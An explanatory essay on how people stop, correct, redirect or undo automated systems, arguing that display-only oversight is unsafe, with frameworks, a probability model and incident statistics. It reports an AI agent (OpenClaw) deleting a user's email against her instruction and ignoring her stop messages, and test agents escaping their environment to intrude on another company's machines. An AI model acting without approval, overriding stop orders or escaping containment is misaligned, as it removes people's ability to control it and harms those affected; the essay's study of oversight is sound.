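# How people stop, correct or redirect automated systems, and why a system that nobody can intervene in is unsafe

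## What counts as a way to intervene in an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include a thermostat, the software a bank uses to block suspicious transfers, and an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as files, accounts and browsers to carry out tasks with many steps. These systems make mistakes, some of which hurt people, so engineers, managers and lawmakers usually want somebody to be able to intervene.

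An intervention channel is a way for a person to change what an automated system does or undo what it has done. A stop is an intervention that halts the system or its effects. An override replaces or rejects one output while the system keeps running. A redirect changes the goal, rule, threshold or data the system works from, so that it continues differently. An undo reverses an effect the system has already had.

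A display-only interface is a screen, alert or report that shows people what a system is doing but gives them no way to change it. Human oversight means monitoring a system and intervening when needed to reduce the harm it may do, and a display supports only the monitoring. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls the powers of review and intervention "inseparable", because someone who sees a fault has to be able to react to it. In Herrmann's account, an interface for intervention lets people perceive selected parts of the process, shows them what they can do, and gives them controls to start, finish and, if necessary, revise an intervention. One of Herrmann's examples of a system without such controls is AI-assisted detection of social fraud, where consequences reach the people concerned automatically and no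 human decision-maker can yet intervene.

Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean only temporary changes after which the automation takes over again. This excludes both the emergency stop and the lasting change of a rule. The narrow sense suits a designer of parking assistants, but the wider sense works better for judging whether a system is safe, because a situation may call for a permanent halt.

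### The benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office pays its claimants every Thursday. Each night, software gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and suspends payment on any claim that scores above 80. A clerk watches the results on a screen that lists each claim, its score, the factors that raised the score and the payment's status.

On Monday morning the clerk notices a score of 91 for a woman who has claimed for years without trouble. The main factor is a second address, which the clerk recognises as the hospital where she is having treatment, so the suspension is a mistake.

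Suppose first that the screen is display-only. The clerk can sort the list, open the factors and export everything to a spreadsheet, but the woman still gets no money on Thursday. A much better screen, with a perfect explanation of every score, wouldn't change that.

If the only change to the screen were a "restore payment" button at the end of each row, the clerk could press it and the payment system would put the claim back into Thursday's run. The money would then arrive, even though the clerk would know no more than before.

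Something fairly close to this happened in the United Kingdom in 2025, with data matching instead of a fraud score. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used flight records to look for people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. In a pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in the country, which led them to drop 12% of the matches before any payment stopped. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do upfront and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment as it opened each one. The auditors estimate that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases it investigated as ineligible. Another 59% either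 proved eligible, some by telephone without further documents, or left the exercise after a payroll check.

HMRC could reinstate a payment, so it had a way to intervene. But the information that would have prompted staff to do so arrived only after the payments had stopped. Within weeks HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check and reinstated some payments automatically. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

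### The links of a channel

The "restore payment" button is the visible part of the benefits office's channel for intervention, which has six links. There must be a signal that something is wrong, which here is the score and the hospital address. A person must understand the signal, have the right to act, and have a control to act with. The control must be connected to the system, so that pressing the button reaches the software that pays people. Finally, the outcome must change, which for the claimant means money in her account on Thursday. If any link fails, she is no better off than she would be with the display alone.

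*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the early links more finely. Information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Each step can fail separately. If the hospital address sits three menus deep, it is available, but the clerk will probably never detect it. A clerk who does find it may misread it as evidence of a false identity. For action, the paper separates the person's capability (permission, skill, willingness) from the intervention's feasibility, meaning whether it exists in this situation, what its drawbacks are, and whether it addresses the risk at all.

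Even when a system's technical controls work, people may be unable to intervene because they lack the authority or are kept from using it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a Polish case from 2014 to 2019 in which an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers at the job centres had formal authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In England in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

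Failures further along are harder to spot, because the person at the screen may think the intervention worked. The clerk's button might change the status column to "restored" while the payment system reads its instructions from a different file. Or the button might work on Monday, but the overnight scoring might suspend the claim again on Tuesday. In both cases the clerk has seen a confirmation and moved on, so only someone who checks whether the money arrived will find the fault.

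All six links also have to work within the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a fault and the harm. That time has to cover noticing, deciding and halting. The clerk has from Monday morning until Thursday's payment run, but an operator beside an industrial robot may have only a fraction of a second.

Stopping authority is a broader right to act: the recognised right of a person or body to order a halt. Permission to restore one payment doesn't give a clerk this authority, but somebody needs it if the software starts suspending hundreds of valid claims a night. The halt must bring the system to a safe state, in which it causes no further harm. Switching off the scoring but leaving the wrongful suspensions in place would not achieve this.

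### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues examine what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, which they also find in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to serve this purpose, and that meeting all four is enough.

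- Causal power is the overseer's actual ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects.
- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when. It includes what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through. Exhaustion can take it away. So can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
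- Fitting intentions mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to the interests of others. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately marks down applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions and is still no safeguard.

The ways a person needs to be able to intervene depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

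A display can greatly improve epistemic access, and it may even help with self-control by making the work less tedious, but it cannot supply causal power. Sterz and colleagues make this point about the "mere observer", who can watch a risk turn into harm but can do nothing about it. They also list five features of technical design and the conditions each usually helps to meet. Explanations of how the system works, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of cases for review add only to knowledge. The other two, options for intervening and the possibility of adapting the system itself, add causal power. These are reasoned judgements, and they concede that some of the mapping still needs empirical research. But it is hard to see how an experiment could overturn this point, because information about a process has no effect on the process until somebody can act on it.

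The clerk with the bare display still has an intervention channel if they can phone the payments team or hand over an emergency grant. A channel only has to let someone change the system's effects, and it doesn't have to run through the software. If the clerk relies on the telephone, the office has to check it as it would the button, by finding out whether anyone answers before Thursday and whether that person is allowed to release the money.

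The button that changes only the status column is a pseudo-option, Sterz and colleagues' term for a control that seems to influence the system but makes no relevant difference. Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. An override that is available for only a split second may also leave the overseer with no causal power, because nobody can use it in time.

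On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The clerk with the bare display is therefore not morally responsible for the missed payment, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn about this arrangement, in which people are held responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it, and everyone else is under the illusion that a human is in control.

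None of the four conditions specifically covers the right to act. A manager's ban on overrides could count as a loss of causal power, since a workplace that ignores overrides takes that power away. The EDPS restates the third condition as "agency", the ability to override when appropriate, which brings in permission and fear of consequences. Gaube and colleagues count authority as part of the person's capability. Checking the right to act separately is safer for someone building an intervention channel, because the Polish job centres could have passed an inspection of their software and still failed on this point alone.

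People who intend to oversee a system properly can fail to do so under ordinary office pressure, without any ill will. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices before they went out. According to the EDPS, staff understood the system well enough to override it and in theory had the power to do so, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

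The frameworks agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers, and the EDPS takes its conditions from the earlier one.

### Approving every decision, or watching and stepping in

The clerk in the benefits office watches software that acts without waiting for approval. The office could instead have had the software propose each suspension, with payment continuing until the clerk clicked "suspend". Engineers tend to say that a person who approves actions is "in the loop" and a person who watches is "on the loop", though usage varies a great deal.

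In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the image of a loop with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An approval gate is thus a point at which the system waits until a person allows the next action. A person on the loop relies instead on overrides and on interrupts, which are commands that break into what a system is already doing.

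Replacing human approval with a human veto reverses what happens when the human does nothing, though the change can look trivial in a specification. Baum and Laux point out that on a widely used scale of automation, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

Suppose the clerk is ill for a week and nobody covers. With the approval gate, no suspensions take effect, so honest and fraudulent claimants both get their money. With the "restore payment" button, every suspension stands, including the mistaken ones. With the display-only screen, the clerk's absence makes no difference to any payment. By Baum and Laux's definition, a clerk with only this screen is not even on the loop, because nothing the clerk does could alter a decision.

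Baum and Laux argue that when someone who could have stepped in looks at a decision and lets it pass, their silence certifies the decision, because they would have prevented a bad one. Someone who can only watch a display has no way to prevent a bad decision, so their silence doesn't show that the decision was good.

An approval gate ensures that a person can affect the outcome, but it does not guarantee that they will use judgement. A clerk who clicks "suspend" two hundred times a day may stop reading. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, affects approvers as well as watchers, and Baum and Laux hold that a person who rubber-stamps every decision is in the loop without overseeing anything. They also define oversight as a watcher's role, so approving decisions never counts as oversight. This is a fairly strict choice of definition, but it reflects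 a practical worry that the approver, as part of the process, may lack the distance to judge it. One person can hold both roles, and sometimes nobody else is available. When one person does both, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

Most real systems combine several arrangements for human intervention. In one example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which is a gate. It picks its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a watcher. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, so a person can influence the braking only by adjusting beforehand how readily it triggers.

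People who oversee a system also differ in when they act. Baum and Laux distinguish people who can step in before a decision takes effect, people who review decisions later and correct the system's future behaviour, and people who set its limits in advance. A clerk who restores a payment on Tuesday is the first kind, and a manager who raises the suspension threshold from 80 to 90 after reading the monthly figures is the second. A clerk who finds the mistake on Friday, after the payment run, and sends the missing money doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because this corrects one past decision without changing the software. Sterz and colleagues do count reversing faulty decisions as part of human oversight, and by Friday it is the only kind of intervention left for the woman in hospital.

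## Why watching a system is not enough to make it safe

The clerk with the display-only screen knew on Monday that a suspension was a mistake but still couldn't get the claimant her money on Thursday. The general argument has four steps.

1. Every automated system will at some time meet a case that its designers did not foresee, and in some of those cases it will do harm.
2. The harm grows with the time that the system keeps running.
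3. Only an action that changes the system or its effects will end the harm.
4. Where nobody can take such an action, better information about the system therefore does not reduce the harm.

### How well the steps hold

The claim about unforeseen cases is strongest for complicated systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are a normal feature of tightly coupled systems, in which the parts affect one another so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can isolate it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that lawmakers should expect these agents to fail.

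An unlucky combination of ordinary conditions can cause a fault. In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. Probably not every system will produce such a surprise, since a kettle may boil water for ten years without one. But watching a system is still not enough if nobody can rule out a surprise in advance.

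In the benefits office, the harm grows every night because the software scores the claims again. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts kept using in bail and sentencing decisions after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, so each further month of use affected more defendants. The Tesla crash, by contrast, was over in an instant, and stopping the car afterwards would have helped nobody. When harm comes all at once, an intervention is useful only within the time budget.

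Faults sometimes end without anyone acting. A program that wrongly deletes old email stops when none is left, but by then the owner has lost all of it. Automatic cut-offs are a more serious exception, since a fuse cuts the current even when nobody is in the room. But an engineer had to anticipate excessive current to fit the fuse, so automatic cut-offs help least with faults that nobody foresaw.

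Information about a danger reduces harm only through some intervention channel, even if that channel is just people avoiding the danger. For example, if a warning light shows that a robot arm is moving wildly, a worker can step back, which changes the effect of the machine. This is a poor channel, because it can't help a worker whom the arm has already trapped.

People still need to watch the system. As Perez points out, people cannot aim a stop at conduct that nobody has observed, and Japan's AI Safety Institute treats observing a system and controlling it as two separate conditions for responding to an incident. But the information need not be complete. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, and about seven hundred of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, because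 it controlled its own machines, could stop it without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI did not trace them to its own test until four days later.

### The chance of halting a fault

Before a person can halt a fault, somebody has to notice it, somebody has to act, and the action has to take effect in time. The chance that all of this happens is:

P(fault halted) = P(noticed) × P(someone acts, given that) × P(the action takes effect in time, given that)

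Each chance after the first is the chance of a step given that the step before it has happened, so the formula holds even if the steps influence one another. The six links of a channel correspond fairly well to these chances. The signal and the person's understanding of it determine the chance of noticing. The right to act and the presence of a control largely determine whether anybody acts, and the connection to the system determines whether the action changes the outcome.

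Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the benefits office notices a fault in its fraud software, a 0.8 chance that someone then acts, and a 0.95 chance that the action works in time. The chance that all three happen is the product, 0.68. Although each step usually succeeds, almost one fault in three is not corrected in time.

Suppose also that the fault suspends 40 valid claims a night. If somebody halts it after two nights, 80 people will have lost their payments. If nobody does, it runs for 30 nights until the next scheduled update and affects 1,200 people. The last column of the table gives the average number of wrongful suspensions for each fault of this kind.

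| Noticed | Someone acts | Takes effect in time | Fault halted | Average wrongful suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 434 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 357 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 797 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

A better screen that raises the chance of noticing from 0.90 to 0.99 spares about 77 people if the control works, but nobody if the control does nothing. An office whose control does nothing would do much better to keep its old screen and install a control that works only half the time, which would spare about 400.

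The product also cannot exceed its smallest factor. If an action has only a 0.1 chance of taking effect, the office stops only one fault in ten, even if it notices every fault and is always willing to act.

The last factor can be low for two reasons. The button may not be connected to the payment system, in which case more information will not help. Or the button may work, but people may press it too late. In that case, a screen that shows the fault a day earlier raises the last factor as well as the first. The office should find out which problem it has before paying for better monitoring.

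A zero for any other factor in the formula is just as bad. Perez describes how, in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. The argument is only that a working control is necessary for safety, not that it guarantees it.

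### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026 Summer Yue lost control of an AI agent that was deleting her email. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where she worked on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers, connect to their email and other accounts, and direct through a chat app. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini desktop computer, and she could send it messages from her phone.

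Yue had let the agent work on a small test inbox for some weeks, and it had gone well. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains what probably went wrong. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the software condenses the older text, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

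Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the chat was filling with the commands the agent was running. One included a comment about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of exceptions. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

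Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". There she stopped it by ending all its processes. By then, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, its reply was "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

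During those three minutes, Yue's phone worked only as a display. It showed her every command promptly and in detail, but nothing she typed into it had any effect. In the formula, the chance of noticing was 1, the chance of acting was 1, and the chance that an action on the phone would take effect was 0. A clearer chat window or an earlier alert would have saved some email by making her start running sooner, but it would have saved none if she had been on a train, with no computer to run to.

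The project's own files suggest that OpenClaw's emergency stop did not recognise its owner's orders, though press reports generally describe an agent that ignored them. Readers told Yue afterwards that the stop existed. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the code, shows that the program had previously recognised only the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have halted the run, though "stop" alone would have.

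The program treated any other message as ordinary conversation. When such messages arrived while the agent was busy, the program by default held them until the current run ended and then passed them on together, according to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of the project's documentation from January. If Yue's copy used this default, her orders were held while the deletions they were meant to prevent went ahead, and the model had no chance to obey them.

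This makes the case a less pure example than it first appears. Yue could have stopped the system from her phone all along, but she didn't know which words would work. Sterz and colleagues would call this a failure of epistemic access, though the distinction made no practical difference to her. Someone watching her email disappear will type whatever comes to mind, and whoever designs the stop command has to plan for that.

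The developers quickly added more stop phrases. Version 2026.2.24 recognises "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and several similar phrases, along with stop words in other languages, and ignores exclamation marks at the end (OpenClaw, 2026). The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now covers all three of the orders that Yue sent. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the program also now passes ordinary messages to the model during a run by default, before the model's next decision. It still lets any command already in progress finish, unless the user has chosen a mode in which a new message aborts the run.

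These changes would probably have saved much of Yue's email. But a message such as "leave my inbox alone" still matches nothing on the list, so it goes to the model as text, and whether anything stops depends on what the model does with it. Yue's instruction to wait for approval had the same weakness, because it existed only as a sentence in the text the model was working from. Nothing outside the model seems to have blocked unapproved deletions, so the requirement for approval was lost when that sentence disappeared.

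### How often nobody stops the system

A case involving one person's inbox is weak evidence of how common such failures are. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms maintained by a non-profit organisation, lists Yue's case as *Incident 1542* (2026). Perez examined the catalogue as it stood in May 2026, a month before Yue's case was added, and asked of each incident whether anything had stopped the system and, if not, whether anything could have.

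The catalogue then held 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the questions and had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez settled their disagreements by rules written down before applying them to the whole set, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. Removing 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part left 1,213.

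In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez found that in 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped it with a switch or a legal power but did not. In the other 632, a way to stop the system was possible in principle but did not exist at the time. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

The remaining 241 incidents did involve a stop, usually by an organisation. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Only 32 involved a technical stop built into the system. Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, is typical of the company decisions.

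These figures fit the three-factor formula loosely. In 65% of the incidents that ran on, no stop existed, so even a perfectly informed observer could not have intervened. Better monitoring might have helped where a stop was available and nobody used it, because there people failed to notice the problem or to act on it. The fit is loose because publicity sometimes works where authority is missing. A company with no legal duty to act may still withdraw a system out of embarrassment, but only if it has some means of doing so.

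For the 632 incidents without a stop, Perez also recorded what was missing. In 506 the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make somebody else use them. In 126 the technology itself was missing. A breakdown by type of harm and by the system's degree of autonomy changes the picture considerably:

| Incidents where no stop existed | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
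|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

For agents and for physical harm, the overall result reverses. A court could order a fraud-scoring program shut down tomorrow if the law allowed it, but no new legal power would have enabled the Tesla's cameras to detect the trailer. Somebody would first have had to build that capability. Perez's category of agents is broad. Of the 30 that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents of the kind Yue was using.

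Some of these numbers are uncertain. The catalogue contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. The 80% therefore describes known failures and does not measure how often people manage to stop AI systems in general. It also depends on where Perez draws the line between a stop and a late reaction. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

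The judgements about whether a stop had been feasible are less reliable than those about what had stopped the system. The two models agreed on only 60% of incidents for the first question, compared with 80% for the second. After correction for chance agreement, the 60% becomes 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the models also does not prove that they are right. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing hard ones, and changed the answer in five.

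The split between authority and technology also depends on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez counted these as cases of missing authority, judging that the main thing lacking was a legal duty to remove the content. But the same coding rules also state that nobody can yet screen such content reliably in advance, and someone who gave that more weight would put many of these cases under missing technology. If all 236 informational cases moved, missing authority would fall from 506 cases to 270, and missing technology would rise from 126 to 362. That is an extreme assumption, since some of these cases have nothing to do with deepfakes, but it shows that the overall result could depend on this one rule.

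The reversal for agents and physical harm depends less on that rule, because few of those cases concern content on platforms. But it rests on only 35 agents and 64 cases of physical harm, and Perez had not registered it as a prediction in advance. The models' labels also matched less often for a system's autonomy than for what had stopped it. The study therefore gives good evidence that reported AI harms usually continue until they end on their own, and that the lack of a way to stop them is a common reason. It also gives a reasonable first estimate of what exactly is missing.

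### Protections that nobody can override

The best objection to the argument is that some protections are safer because nobody can override them in the moment. A time lock keeps a bank's safe shut until morning, even if a robber threatens the staff. A microwave oven switches off when its door opens, and the cook can't override this. People tire, panic and give in to pressure, so an override would make both devices more dangerous. If the lack of an override can make a system safer, it seems wrong to say that a system nobody can intervene in is unsafe.

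These examples, however, take away a person's power to continue, not the power to halt. The cook can't run the oven with the door open but can turn it off at any time. Installing a limit that the staff can't lift gives up much less control than removing the stop button. Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, which Perez quotes, calls for both built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a human overseer who can decide whether to intervene or stop the system.

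Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders, and a sudden shutdown in a chemical plant can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. Keeping an instant stop away from passers-by in the plant is sensible, but trained operators can still shut the plant down by following steps in a fixed order. Perez's examples show that the fastest and most widely available stop is not always the best one, but nobody has concluded from them that a chemical plant should have no way to shut down.

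The objection is harder to answer when an automatic protection acts wrongly. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be too high. The software acted on faulty sensor readings and contributed to two fatal crashes, in which the crews did not manage to counter it in time. In March 2019, after the second crash, the American aviation regulator grounded every aircraft of the type on preliminary evidence, which protected later passengers and crews.

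The grounding worked on a fleet over months, but the crews had needed something that worked on one aircraft within minutes. This generally happens when designers remove an override, which moves the intervention to the design, to maintenance, or to a recall. Whether the move is safe depends on how much harm the system can do before the slower intervention takes effect.

Suppose the benefits office limits the software to 50 suspensions a night, no clerk can lift that limit, and a manager reviews the results once a week and can switch the software off. If the software goes wrong right after a review, it can suspend at most 350 valid claims before the next one. The office may find that acceptable if it can repay people quickly. Without the limit, the software might suspend thousands of valid claims in a single night, and a weekly review would be far too slow.

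A designer deciding whether to let people override a protection can compare two risks. Let *a* be the number of times a year that the protection acts wrongly and a person would rightly override it, and *A* the harm that each override would prevent. Let *b* be the number of times a year that the protection is right and a person would wrongly override it, and *B* the harm that each override would cause. Removing the override is safer if *b* × *B* is greater than *a* × *A*. For the microwave, *a* is practically zero, because hardly anyone has a good reason to run it with the door open. For MCAS, *A* was the loss of an aircraft, so even a very small *a* mattered. Designers will tend to underestimate *a*, because it includes cases that nobody foresaw.

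A recall also needs a working channel. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models after a US government order, trained a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to, and restored general access on 1 July. It could withdraw them because people use those models through services the company can switch off. Recall is much harder once others hold copies of a model. Perez describes how the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, since an outsider can't readily confirm that no copy survives.

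Perez proposes building a delay into actions that nobody can undo. A bank could hold a transfer before making it final, and an email program could keep deleted messages recoverable. The delay works even if nobody is at the controls when a fault occurs, and it gives people time to intervene by whatever means they have. Being able to recover deleted messages would have been enough for Yue, and she would not have had to run to her computer.

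The objection therefore shows that safety doesn't require everybody on the spot to be able to override everything at any moment. But somebody must still be able to change the system before the harm becomes intolerable. With some systems, the first failure would already be intolerable and would happen too fast for anyone to interrupt. A recall would come too late, so people have to intervene before the system starts, by changing its design or refusing to switch it on.

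## Choosing between stopping, correcting, redirecting and undoing

How people should intervene in a system depends on how far the fault reaches, whether the system can safely halt, and whether anyone can reverse its effects. Stopping a whole payment system to correct one claim does needless damage, but correcting claims one at a time isn't enough if a wrong rule produces new errors every night.

### Six levels of intervention

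Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require from the person. The levels apply both to continuous control, as in a car that parks itself, and to decisions about separate cases. Maintenance alerts fall between the two, because software monitors a pump continuously but an operator decides what to do about each warning. Herrmann mentions hiring only briefly, but the levels are easy to apply to it.

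1. The person pauses the process or rejects an output. A driver pauses the parking until a group of small children has passed, and a plant operator ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing. An employer could hold back a rejection until a missing reference arrives.
2. The person takes over or changes the output. A driver who sees the car about to roll onto the soil around a tree parks by hand. A recruiter moves a rejected applicant onto the shortlist.
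3. The person changes data, thresholds or rules for the present occasion. The driver has the car change direction further from the tree, and the operator raises the pressure fluctuation that counts as a defect. A recruiter corrects a degree that the software failed to recognise and has it score the application again.
4. The person tries out a change to learn what it does. The operator checks whether earlier warnings that proved correct would still have appeared under the higher threshold. A recruiter reruns last year's applications without the penalty for career gaps.
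5. The person changes how the system will handle a future period or a type of future case. An operator could raise the threshold for one type of pump during a heatwave, and an employer could drop the career-gap penalty for the next hiring round.
6. The person influences several linked processes and has to consider their side effects. Pausing one self-parking car in a full garage may block three others. Raising the bar for one vacancy may send its applicants to another.

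Herrmann derives this order from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | What the person must know | Time needed | What keeps running | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause or reject | That something is wrong, and when to resume | Seconds | Everything except the paused process or rejected output | The cause of the fault |
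| 2. Take over or modify | The right action or answer | As long as the task takes by hand | The automation in the background, and all other cases | The next case with the same fault |
| 3. Change data or thresholds for this case | Which input or setting caused the error | Minutes | The system, with altered settings for this case | The same error in other cases |
| 4. Try out changes | What a good result looks like | Hours or days | Usually the normal process | Harm that continues during the trial |
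| 5. Change future cases | Which cases the change will affect | Minutes to enter, weeks to judge | The system, under the new rule | Decisions already made |
| 6. Influence linked processes | How the processes affect one another | Often days | All the processes, on a changed plan | Side effects that nobody foresaw |

Pausing the system (level 1) requires knowing only that something is wrong, so it is often the best first step while people look for the cause. The higher levels require more knowledge and usually affect more cases, so a mistake there does more damage.

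One person seldom has access to all six options. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for every diagnosis that the fault affects. A radiologist who keeps finding the same error therefore needs a way to report it to someone who can change the tool.

### Temporary interventions and permanent changes

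Herrmann's temporary interventions end after a set time or event, and everyone they affect must be able to see whether they have ended. For example, many lorries have a brake assistant that prevents rear-end collisions but may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch it off at such places and then forget to switch it on again. A temporary control would suspend the assistant, reactivate it after a preset time and signal that it was on again.

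An emergency stop shuts the system down until somebody restarts it. Because a restart may be slow and expensive, people tend to avoid the stop and use workarounds, which are unplanned or unauthorized ways of doing the task. A clerk with no override might enter a false address to bring a claimant's fraud score below 80. The claimant would get her money, but the office's records would be wrong.

A permanent change to a system is a reconfiguration rather than an intervention. In Herrmann's example of an intervention, a knob on an office coffee machine adds water to a single cup, so the next person can still rely on getting the usual amount. If almost everyone turns the knob up, somebody should change the preset amount. Similarly, if drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, the assistant itself needs changing. An organisation has to record interventions and the reasons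 for them to notice such patterns.

Automatic resumption suits a system that works properly but is in an unusual situation. It is dangerous when the system is faulty, because the harm starts again when the timer runs out. Herrmann would even let a system end an intervention that might be dangerous. That may be reasonable for a brake assistant, but someone who has stopped a faulty machine needs it to stay stopped. Designers therefore need to offer both a stop that ends automatically and one that doesn't, and label them clearly. They have little experience to draw on. Herrmann has found only isolated temporary controls, such as the party mode on a heating system, and no complete interface to study.

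### Acting before, during or after an effect

An approval gate works before an action takes effect, an interrupt works during it, and an undo works after it. Suppose an agent is about to change 500 customers' addresses in a database, and all the new addresses are wrong. At an approval gate, a person can reject the changes before any are made. With an interrupt, a person who notices the mistake after 60 changes can stop the agent and leave the other 440 records unchanged. With an undo, the office can restore the old addresses from a backup even after the agent has changed all 500.

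If the agent is sending 500 letters instead, nobody can take back the ones already sent. Interrupting it after 60 letters still stops the other 440, but only an approval gate can protect the first person on the list. This is why irreversible actions need approval in advance, especially when a single action can do serious harm.

A gate needs someone available to approve actions, and it delays correct actions as well as wrong ones. An interrupt works only if someone is watching and the action lasts long enough to stop partway. An undo needs a record of the earlier state and has to happen before the effect spreads. If the office has already posted a parcel to the wrong address, correcting the database won't bring it back.

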